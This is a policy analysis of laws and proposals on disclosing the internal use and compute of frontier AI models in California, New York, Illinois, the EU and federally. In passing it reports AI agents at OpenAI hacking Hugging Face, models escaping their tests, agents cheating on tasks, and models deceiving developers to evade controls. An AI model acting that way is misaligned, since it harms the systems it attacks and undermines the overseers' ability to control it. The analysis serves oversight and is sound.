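Under the law, a large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it looks for and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from its own internal use of AI. When it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. But the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that only its own staff use.

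The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summary doesn't have to include how many copies of a model are running or what work they do. A company that never assessed the risk would have nothing to summarise, but it would probably be breaking its own framework, which is also an offence.

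"Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.

A company that used a secret model to take over a market or win political influence by legal means would therefore have nothing to report. Falls in share prices don't count as damage, so a trading model could cut billions from the stock market's value without meeting the definition. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, which could include some military uses of AI.

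### Who can read the reports?

California exempts the quarterly summaries from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff who need to see them. The legislature reasoned that the information could threaten public safety.

The public sees the frameworks and the reports on released models. A company can black out parts of these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years. From January 2027 the state will also publish a yearly report on safety incidents, without naming the companies. The law doesn't require a similar report on internal use.

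Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic brings in that much revenue in about eight minutes. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report safety incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

The revenue test is especially bad at covering secretive companies. A startup with billions of dollars from investors but no product has no revenue, so it doesn't have to send summaries of its internal risks, however powerful its model is.

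### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses almost the same definitions as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

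The main addition in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is a register of large frontier developers. Each must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement every two years. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

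A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a listed company only has to name owners of 50% or more. So OpenAI will have to tell New York more about its owners than Anthropic will, although many large holders of Anthropic's shares are already public under US securities rules.

Illinois has a similar register and also requires a yearly audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, and Dougherty (2026) of Capitol News Illinois describes the audit requirement as the first in the United States. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and checks whether the developer has followed the law and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish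 the auditor's report within 30 days, with sensitive parts removed.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | Register in January 2027, framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 for the strictest rules |
| Revenue test for most duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
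| Summaries of internal risk | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | Usually every three months | No fixed schedule |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

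### Does the EU's law cover internal use?

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show "significant generality" and can do many different tasks well. If training a model took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also apply these rules to a model below that threshold if it is capable enough.

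Developers must keep records of each model's training compute and energy use, but regulators see the records only on request. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign it that year. Developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply.

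The EU AI Act's rules on models apply when a developer places a model on the market, which a company using a model internally doesn't seem to do. But Kwon and Casper identify a way the Act could still apply. A company usually has to build a model into a larger system before its staff can use it, for example by connecting it to the company's code and tools. The Act treats supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service. Under one of the Act's explanatory recitals, a model inside such a system counts as placed on the market.

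The same recital also exempts a model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if people's rights are not affected. Anthropic would have trouble relying on this exemption if it used a model to build the next Claude, because it sells Claude to the public. A firm that trades with its own money would have a much better case.

Even when the Act applies, the regulator may learn little about a model that stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that developers send detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market, but for purely internal models, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

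### The first year of enforcement

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an early test of incident reporting under California's AI safety law. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

This is partly because the law generally defines a "critical safety incident" as one involving a death, an injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and there is no sign that the attack killed anyone or did $1 billion of damage. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

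New York and Illinois copied that definition, so their 72-hour reporting rules wouldn't have required OpenAI to report the attack either. The EU's Code seems broader, since it covers "serious cybersecurity breaches" even when the developer never releases the model.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack the same month. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, an order to hand over information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

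The California Attorney General's November lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, according to his *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The case relies at least partly on public nuisance, a legal idea much older than AI laws that covers many kinds of harm to a community, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A state can therefore act against an AI company over an incident that the state's AI law didn't require the company to report.

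It is hard to tell how well the rest of SB 53 is working. On the usual schedule, a large developer would have sent at least three summaries of internal risk by December 2026, but the public can't check whether any arrived. The governor's office has referred to "dozens of recent incidents" of AI models escaping their tests, but the public also can't tell how many led to official reports. In the EU, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026 under the Act's timetable.

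### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper identified three weaknesses in January 2026, before New York finished its law and Illinois passed one.

The laws are unclear about when internal use counts. In California and New York, a developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risks before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word, and Illinois copied the wording. A company could take it to mean ten engineers using a model for a month, or a thousand agents running day and night. New York's new office can write rules, so it could define the word without new legislation.

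The laws also rely on assessments at fixed moments, while internal models can change every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January. In February, engineers keep training it on the company's own code and connect it to more tools. By March it may be far more capable, yet the company can treat each change as too small to report. The next quarterly summary may mention the difference but won't include the test results behind it.

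The EU's Code tries to address this by requiring a new assessment when, for example, a model gets more tools or more computing power to run on. But the developer judges whether the change is large enough to undermine its earlier conclusions. The newer state laws keep the quarterly schedule, so this gap remains.

The third weakness is that regulators can't find out which internal models exist. A regulator can't tell whether the law applies to a company without knowing how much compute the company used, but it may have no right to demand that figure until it knows the law applies. By contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power stations, and drug companies must submit their plans for a clinical trial before it starts.

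The registers in New York and Illinois will help regulators identify developers, including those that California doesn't yet know about. But a company that registers gives its name, addresses, owners and contacts, not a list of its models. A company that wrongly believes it is below the threshold won't register.

Illinois's audits will go further from 2028, since an outsider will be able to check a company's claims against its records. California has also passed two laws on outside checks. SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends making independent oversight mandatory, which would require further legislation.

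### What can employees report?

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has failed to report something. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or managers about a serious danger. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

California's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that the company had moved thousands of chips to a secret model might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

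The law also doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR among those an employee can safely warn, so its new protections may not cover a dispute like the one over Tomek Korbak's dealings with METR. Illinois has similar protections for employees, but New York's RAISE Act has none.

### Why strong models can fall below the threshold

Legislators chose training compute because it gives a simple rule. A company can estimate the number of operations before it starts training, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms the paperwork. Training costs also rise with compute, so the companies above the threshold can usually afford to comply.

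Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high, so outsiders may have wrongly assumed that the state laws covered some of them.

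These laws probably still apply to Anthropic in part. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that at least one model exceeded the threshold, which would make Anthropic a large frontier developer that must publish a framework and send summaries about that model. But SB 53 doesn't require it to publish risk assessments for models below 10^26 operations, or to report critical safety incidents that involve only those models. Anthropic has already published detailed test results for its models, so for now the public loses little information.

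Better algorithms make a fixed threshold weaker every year. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Stix and colleagues start from, the compute needed to match an older model after t years is:

operations needed = 10^26 ÷ 3^t

A model that took 10^26 operations to train at the end of 2025 would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. Soon after, it would fall below even the EU's threshold. Companies may use the savings to train larger models that still exceed the threshold, but a company that only wanted to match the older model could stay below it.

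The threshold also measures only the computing used to train one model, while a company's power may depend on all its chips. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips could do 10^26 operations in a little over two days. The company could spend the rest of the year running experiments and using models internally, and none of this would count toward the legal total for a model it had already trained.

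SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led by Scott Singer, also treats which companies to cover as one of the main open questions. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. That defence is reasonable, but the law will gather less evidence if it doesn't cover some of the strongest models.

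### Would a trading firm have to report?

Jane Street's data centre in Texas has 4,032 GPUs. Suppose that the firm used all of them to train one model for 90 days, that each chip can do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and that the work reached 40% of that speed:

4,032 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The training run would pass the EU's threshold after about 29 days and the American one after about 287. The 40% is generous, since Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35%. At 15%, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, still just above the EU's threshold.

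| Test | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is 3.1 × 10^25 operations enough? | No | Yes, for the strictest rules |
| Is the firm's revenue high enough? | Yes, $39.6 billion in 2025 | No revenue test |
| Is a price model general enough? | No | No |
| Is a general language model general enough? | Yes | Yes, but the exception for internal processes may apply |
| Must the firm report on this training run? | No | Not for a price model, and probably not for an internal language model |

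The single site is too small for the American threshold, but Jane Street as a whole may not be. If it has 50,000 similar chips and could use them together at the same efficiency, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 23 days. Its chips are spread over several sites, which would make such a run harder but perhaps not impossible.

A trading firm could train a price model with ten or a hundred times the threshold compute without taking on any duties under the three states' laws. The model would fail the requirement for general output because it only predicts prices, even if its training data, drawn from thousands of shares, bonds and currencies, counted as broad.

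If Jane Street trained a general language model with more than 10^26 operations, it would become a large frontier developer, even without selling access to the model. It would then have to publish a safety framework and send summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use. New York's law would apply because the firm is headquartered there and would presumably develop the model at least partly in the state. As a privately held company, it would also have to name its largest owners.

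The firm might avoid this by downloading a powerful model that someone else trained and adapting it for its own use. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or plans to use, so a firm that added only a little training would probably not qualify, even if the finished model was as capable as one it had trained from scratch.

In the EU, the first question would be whether staff there used the model. If they did, and the firm traded only with its own money, it could argue that the model served a purely internal process. A bank that used the same model to advise customers would have a weaker argument, because its advice is a service to others.

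### The federal order that covered computing clusters

A US rule once required companies to report large groups of AI chips, whatever they were used for. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the government to collect reports from companies using more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

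The order's initial threshold for a cluster was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second. The machines had to be in one data centre, with network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. The cluster threshold measures speed, whereas the 10^26 threshold measures the total number of operations used in training.

Jane Street's Texas site would have been well below the threshold for clusters:

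4,032 × (2.5 × 10^15) ≈ 1.0 × 10^19 operations a second

That is a tenth of the threshold. The order didn't specify a number format, and the chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit arithmetic, but even then the site would reach only a fifth of the threshold.

At the slower speed, a cluster needs 40,000 of these chips to qualify. If each chip needs 2,090 watts, the cluster needs about 84 megawatts. The 100 to 200 megawatt data centre that Jane Street has discussed building would therefore have been large enough to report if filled with such chips, whether they ran a price model or a chatbot.

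The order would still have missed part of a trading firm's computing power. A firm with 100,000 chips spread equally over five sites would have had only 20,000 at each, so no site would have qualified at the slower speed. When Jane Street rents chips from CoreWeave, CoreWeave possesses the cluster and would have been the obvious company to report it, but the order did not require CoreWeave to say what its customers were computing.

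These reports also went to the government rather than the public. But officials could have learned from them about a large new cluster before anyone used it to train a model, and could then have asked its owner who was renting it.

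## What further disclosure is proposed, and would it work?

The main proposals of 2026 focus more on AI models and the research behind them than on chips. California lawmakers introduced the two boldest on 7 December. One bill would put state-assigned evaluators inside the largest AI companies. The other would make those companies report monthly how they divide their computing power and limit how much of it they use for AI research. A draft federal law could override much of both bills.

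### What could companies disclose about internal models?

Charnock and colleagues list questions that a developer should answer about the models it uses internally. The table gives examples from each of their four categories.

| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research skill, how far internal models surpass public ones, and the share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models |
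| Usage | What tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors the models, and whether it has tried to fool its own monitoring |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access |

The number of employees with access is directly relevant to concerns about concentrated power, because a coup through exclusive access depends on a model that very few people can use.

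The share of internal inference that goes to internally deployed models is of limited use unless outsiders also know how much internal inference there is in total. Suppose one company spends 5% of its compute on internal inference, and internally deployed models use 80% of that. A second company spends 20% of its compute on internal inference, and these models use 30% of that. The first company would report the higher share, but the second devotes more of its total compute to these models (6% against 4%).

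Charnock and colleagues' definition of internally deployed models also includes public models that do sensitive work such as AI research, yet they describe this figure as a comparison between internally deployed and public models. Anyone writing a rule based on the figure would have to decide which group a public model that writes training code belongs in.

They suggest that companies start with four disclosures that carry little risk:

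1. which worrying behaviours they watch for, and how they would respond
2. how internal models differ from public ones in relevant abilities
3. what safety measures they use
4. how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews

This shorter list omits the share of inference and the number of people with access, so a company could follow it and still leave out much of what an outsider worried about power would want to know.

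Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The earlier reports would help cover models that change between quarterly reports, though the company would still judge which changes were significant.

A company could also understate its risks, and an outsider with no access to its systems couldn't check. Charnock and colleagues think the incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record could embarrass the company later. That seems optimistic when false reports could protect a lead worth billions. They also describe a better safeguard, which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tried when they gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

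### Measuring how fast AI takes over research

A 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which Charnock and colleagues draw on, is about how fast AI is automating AI research. A company that moves chips and staff from serving customers to internal work may be handing more of its research to AI. Other useful signs are how long AI agents work alone, how much of their work people check, and how often the agents cheat on tasks or try to escape the company's control.

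Companies could publish some of this without revealing how many chips they have. A company might set its January research compute at 100 and report 180 in June, which would show an 80% increase. An index like this would have helped in the dispute about Anthropic's research speed, where much depends on whether research compute nearly quadrupled or only doubled.

An index has limits too, because outsiders could follow each company's growth but couldn't tell which one was ahead. If two companies both report 180, one may have added ten times as many chips as the other.

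### Asking cloud companies who their customers are

Banks have to check who their customers are, and governments could ask the same of companies that rent out AI chips. These companies would verify each customer's identity and owners, record how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and report large customers to a regulator. The regulator could then add up what each customer rents from different companies.

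The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered Jane Street or Anthropic, because both are American.

A cloud company doesn't need to read a customer's data to estimate the size of a training run. If it rents 20,000 Blackwell chips to one customer for 30 days, and they work at 40% of their 16-bit speed, they can do:

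20,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 operations

That would be enough to train a model above the EU's threshold, so the regulator would know to ask what the customer was doing. But the customer might instead have used the chips to run a hundred small experiments or a chatbot.

Resale makes these reports harder to interpret. A neocloud that rents chips to Microsoft might truthfully name Microsoft as its customer and leave the real user unknown. Each reseller would also have to report its customers. Reports from cloud companies would still miss the chips that Google, Meta and SpaceX own and use themselves.

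### Registers of chips and clusters

A register of owners could fill that gap. Unlike President Biden's revoked order, it could count all of an owner's sites together, so a trading firm couldn't avoid registering by spreading its chips across several sites.

Governments could also start with the sellers, since a handful of companies supply most AI chips. Each company could report who bought its chips and where they went, and owners would then report when they moved or resold them. A good register of these reports would give researchers a count of chip sales, which they now have to estimate.

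Smuggled chips wouldn't appear on the register, though electricity records would help inspectors find sites whose owners had failed to register. The register could show that OpenAI or Jane Street had doubled its number of chips, but not whether the new ones trained a model, served customers or forecast share prices.

### Evaluators inside the company

California's Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1) would strengthen SB 53, the state's existing law on frontier AI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers.

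Anthropic invited METR in and could remove non-public information from the published study. A state-assigned evaluator wouldn't need the company's invitation. The public might still learn little, because evaluators could see everything and report only to officials.

According to Mowshowitz's review of both bills, *RTFB* (2026), AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. The lower threshold could cover many of Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which fell below 10^26. At the current rate of progress, though, better algorithms would offset the change in about two years.

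The strictest rules would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, which would close SB 53's gap for well-funded startups without revenue. A training run of 10^25 operations costs at most about $56 million by Denain and Wu's formula, so a company could train one model above the new threshold and still avoid the strictest rules. But a sustained research programme would soon pass $100 million.

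The bill would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether that attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. Developers would have to report incidents to the government within 24 hours, or alert an authority within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

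Finding enough people who can do this work may be hard. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, published a month before the bill, warned that California needed to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

### Monthly reports and a limit on research

Under Senate Bill 27 (SB 27), developers would report every month how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Analyzing SB 27* that the published reports would also describe the abilities of frontier models and include surveys of how much AI speeds up employees' work.

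The bill applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, counting both compute and staff. From 1 April 2027 it would restrict such a company in two ways:

1. The company could spend only a fixed percentage of its compute on frontier AI research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents.
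2. For a set period after training a frontier model, the company could sell the model, test it or use it for safety work, but not use it to automate AI research.

The waiting period would let customers use a new model before the company's own researchers do, reversing the order that worries people most. The bill doesn't yet set the percentage or the length of the wait.

The effect of the limit depends heavily on that percentage. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and roughly $6.5 billion of it did not go to serving customers. Suppose that all of this counted as research and that the limit was 50%. With the same total budget, research spending would fall to $4.45 billion, or 68% of its former level. In Greenblatt's formula for research progress, that has this effect:

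0.68^0.45 ≈ 0.84

Research would slow by about 16%. The slowdown could be greater, because the limit also covers the chips that run AI research agents, which the formula counts as labour.

Because the limit is a percentage, it wouldn't stop research from growing. If a company quadrupled its total compute, it could also quadruple its research compute. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could restrict progress in other ways or set a minimum share for safety work.

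The monthly reports have an important gap because SB 27 puts research by AI agents in the same category as training and experiments. Dean and Larsen suggested a separate category for "internal inference". Under SB 27, if a company moved half its experimental chips to running a secret model, the total for research would stay the same. Only the sections on abilities and employees might show the change.

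Independent checks of the reports would start in October 2028, eighteen months after the limit takes effect. Lifland and colleagues note that until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself. They list the bill's weaknesses as supporters who want it to slow AI down and have advised one of its sponsors.

### A federal law that could override both

The Great American AI Act is a draft bill by US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

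For three years, the draft would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws. California's public nuisance case against OpenAI could therefore probably continue, but the draft would probably block SB 27's limit on research. A state register of computing clusters might survive, because it would cover chips regardless of what they ran.

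In return, companies would face federal rules much like the state laws. Developers with more than $500 million of revenue would publish a safety framework and hire a federally licensed auditor. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the audits would begin within a year and repeat every six months, twice as often as Illinois will require. Auditors could see unredacted documents, although companies could set reasonable limits to protect trade secrets.

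The draft is stronger than SB 53 in one respect, because an incident can count as critical without having caused actual harm. But it leaves out cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It also keeps the 10^26 threshold and has no register of developers and their owners. The maximum fine is $1 million a day, about half a percent of what Anthropic earns in a day at its third-quarter rate.

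The draft may never become law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In July 2026 Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on the new draft's frontier rules. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January must start again.

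### Three tests

The table shows how each proposal would apply to an AI company's unreleased model, a trading firm's cluster that runs price models, and a data-centre tenant whose name the landlord keeps secret.

| Proposal | Internal model | Trading firm's cluster | Unnamed tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues' questions | Yes, if the company answers honestly | No | No |
| Measures of research automation | Indirectly | No | No |
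| Cloud customer identification | No | Only rented chips | Yes, if it rents the chips |
| Register of chips or large clusters | No | Yes, if it is large enough | Yes, if it owns the chips |
| AB 1 | Yes, to the evaluators | No | No |
| SB 27 | Probably | No | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Partly, to auditors | No | No |

No single proposal passes all three tests. The model rules leave out price models, and the chip rules don't reveal what the chips run. Adding AB 1 to cloud reports and a register would cover all three cases, but mostly officials would see the information, since governments would probably keep the names of customers and sites confidential.

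The last column has two answers because "tenant" can mean either a cloud customer or a company that leases an empty building and installs its own chips. The second kind isn't a cloud customer, so it would show up only in a register.

### Could disclosure expose trade secrets or help attackers?

Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries, delay publishing the most sensitive facts, and give the details to regulators or evaluators in confidence, so that rivals don't learn about plans such as a new training run. Companies already publish some of this information when it suits them. For example, OpenAI has said that its "mini" and "nano" models are smaller versions of its main ones.

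The harder problem is who decides what counts as a secret. If the company decides alone, it can remove the evidence that outsiders most need, as critics found when they tried to check METR's study of Anthropic. California's current law partly addresses this by requiring companies to describe what they remove and keep the unredacted version.

In assessing the security risks of disclosure, Charnock and colleagues distinguish between the methods a company uses to train a model to behave well and the monitoring it uses to catch bad behavior. Publishing the training methods gives attackers little help, but publishing details of the monitoring gives them more. Most figures about compute are safer still. Knowing that a company uses 60% of its compute for research doesn't help a thief steal a model. Evaluators inside the company are a greater risk, because each is another person a spy could bribe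 or hack.

Requiring companies to publish any weakness they find in their own controls may also discourage them from looking hard. Confidential reviews reduce this problem, but the public then has to rely on the reviewer.

### Would it make the race faster?

If Google learned that Anthropic had moved a large part of its compute from customers to research, it might do the same. Because of this risk, Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give such figures only to regulators or to outsiders who promise to keep them secret.

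SB 27 would make the figures public but hold every covered company to the same limit, so a rival already at the limit could not respond by giving research a larger share. The rival could still buy more chips, and developers beyond California's reach would not be bound by the limit.

Secrecy can also contribute to a race, because a company that can't see what its rivals are doing may assume the worst. Dylan Patel already tells a large audience that the leading companies are moving compute to research. Nobody has good evidence on whether an official figure on this would calm competitors or alarm them.

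### Who would bear the cost?

Supporters say the federal bills spare small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). SB 27's threshold of $1 billion a year has the same effect.

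A company of that size already has to track its chips to run its business, so a monthly table should cost it little. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company first lists its internal models and decides who will report on them. Evaluators and repeated safety tests would cost more.

The reports on chips could be harder on small firms, because a neocloud with a few dozen employees would have to check its customers and their owners. A threshold based on the number of chips each customer rents would spare it most of that work while still covering large customers that rent from small providers.

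### Staying under a limit by relabelling

SB 27 counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half of its chips for research with 16-bit arithmetic, and half for customers with 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. Research takes 50% of its compute when measured in chip-hours, but about a third when measured in operations. The company could therefore meet a 40% limit on research without reassigning any chips.

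Lifland and colleagues worry more about models below 10^25 operations, which both restrictions exempt. Algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below the threshold may be better at AI research than the older, larger one that the waiting period would allow. A company could use the small model for its research and keep the large one for customers. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or changing this exemption.

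Research could also move to other companies. A startup could buy access to a new model on the day of its release and use it for AI research with no waiting period, and the results could reach the model's developer. The startup's chips wouldn't count towards the developer's limit.

Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon likes AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because he too has doubts about limits on shares of compute, while his colleague Jason Wolfe supports both bills. A rule that only required companies to report their compute would give them less reason to relabel it, since a high figure would not break any limit.

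### Could companies simply leave California?

Moving chips out of state wouldn't do much to help a company avoid a law that applies to developers rather than data centres. A California law that covered only computers inside the state would miss much of what it is meant to control, because many of the chips are already outside it. Anthropic, for example, uses large sites in Indiana and Tennessee.

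Moving the company would be harder, because its researchers and many of its customers live in California. A developer might instead argue in court that one state can't limit research in another. That argument is stronger against SB 27's limit on research than against a duty to report, and it wouldn't apply to a federal law.

A federal law wouldn't stop a company from moving research abroad. But the company would need chips, electricity and buildings there, and large sites take years to build. Registers and cloud reports could help officials notice such a move if they also covered American companies' chips in other countries.

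Timing may matter before any of these disputes reaches a court. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. That leaves less than three months before SB 27's restrictions are due to start. Lifland and colleagues think even that start date could be too late, because they expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027.
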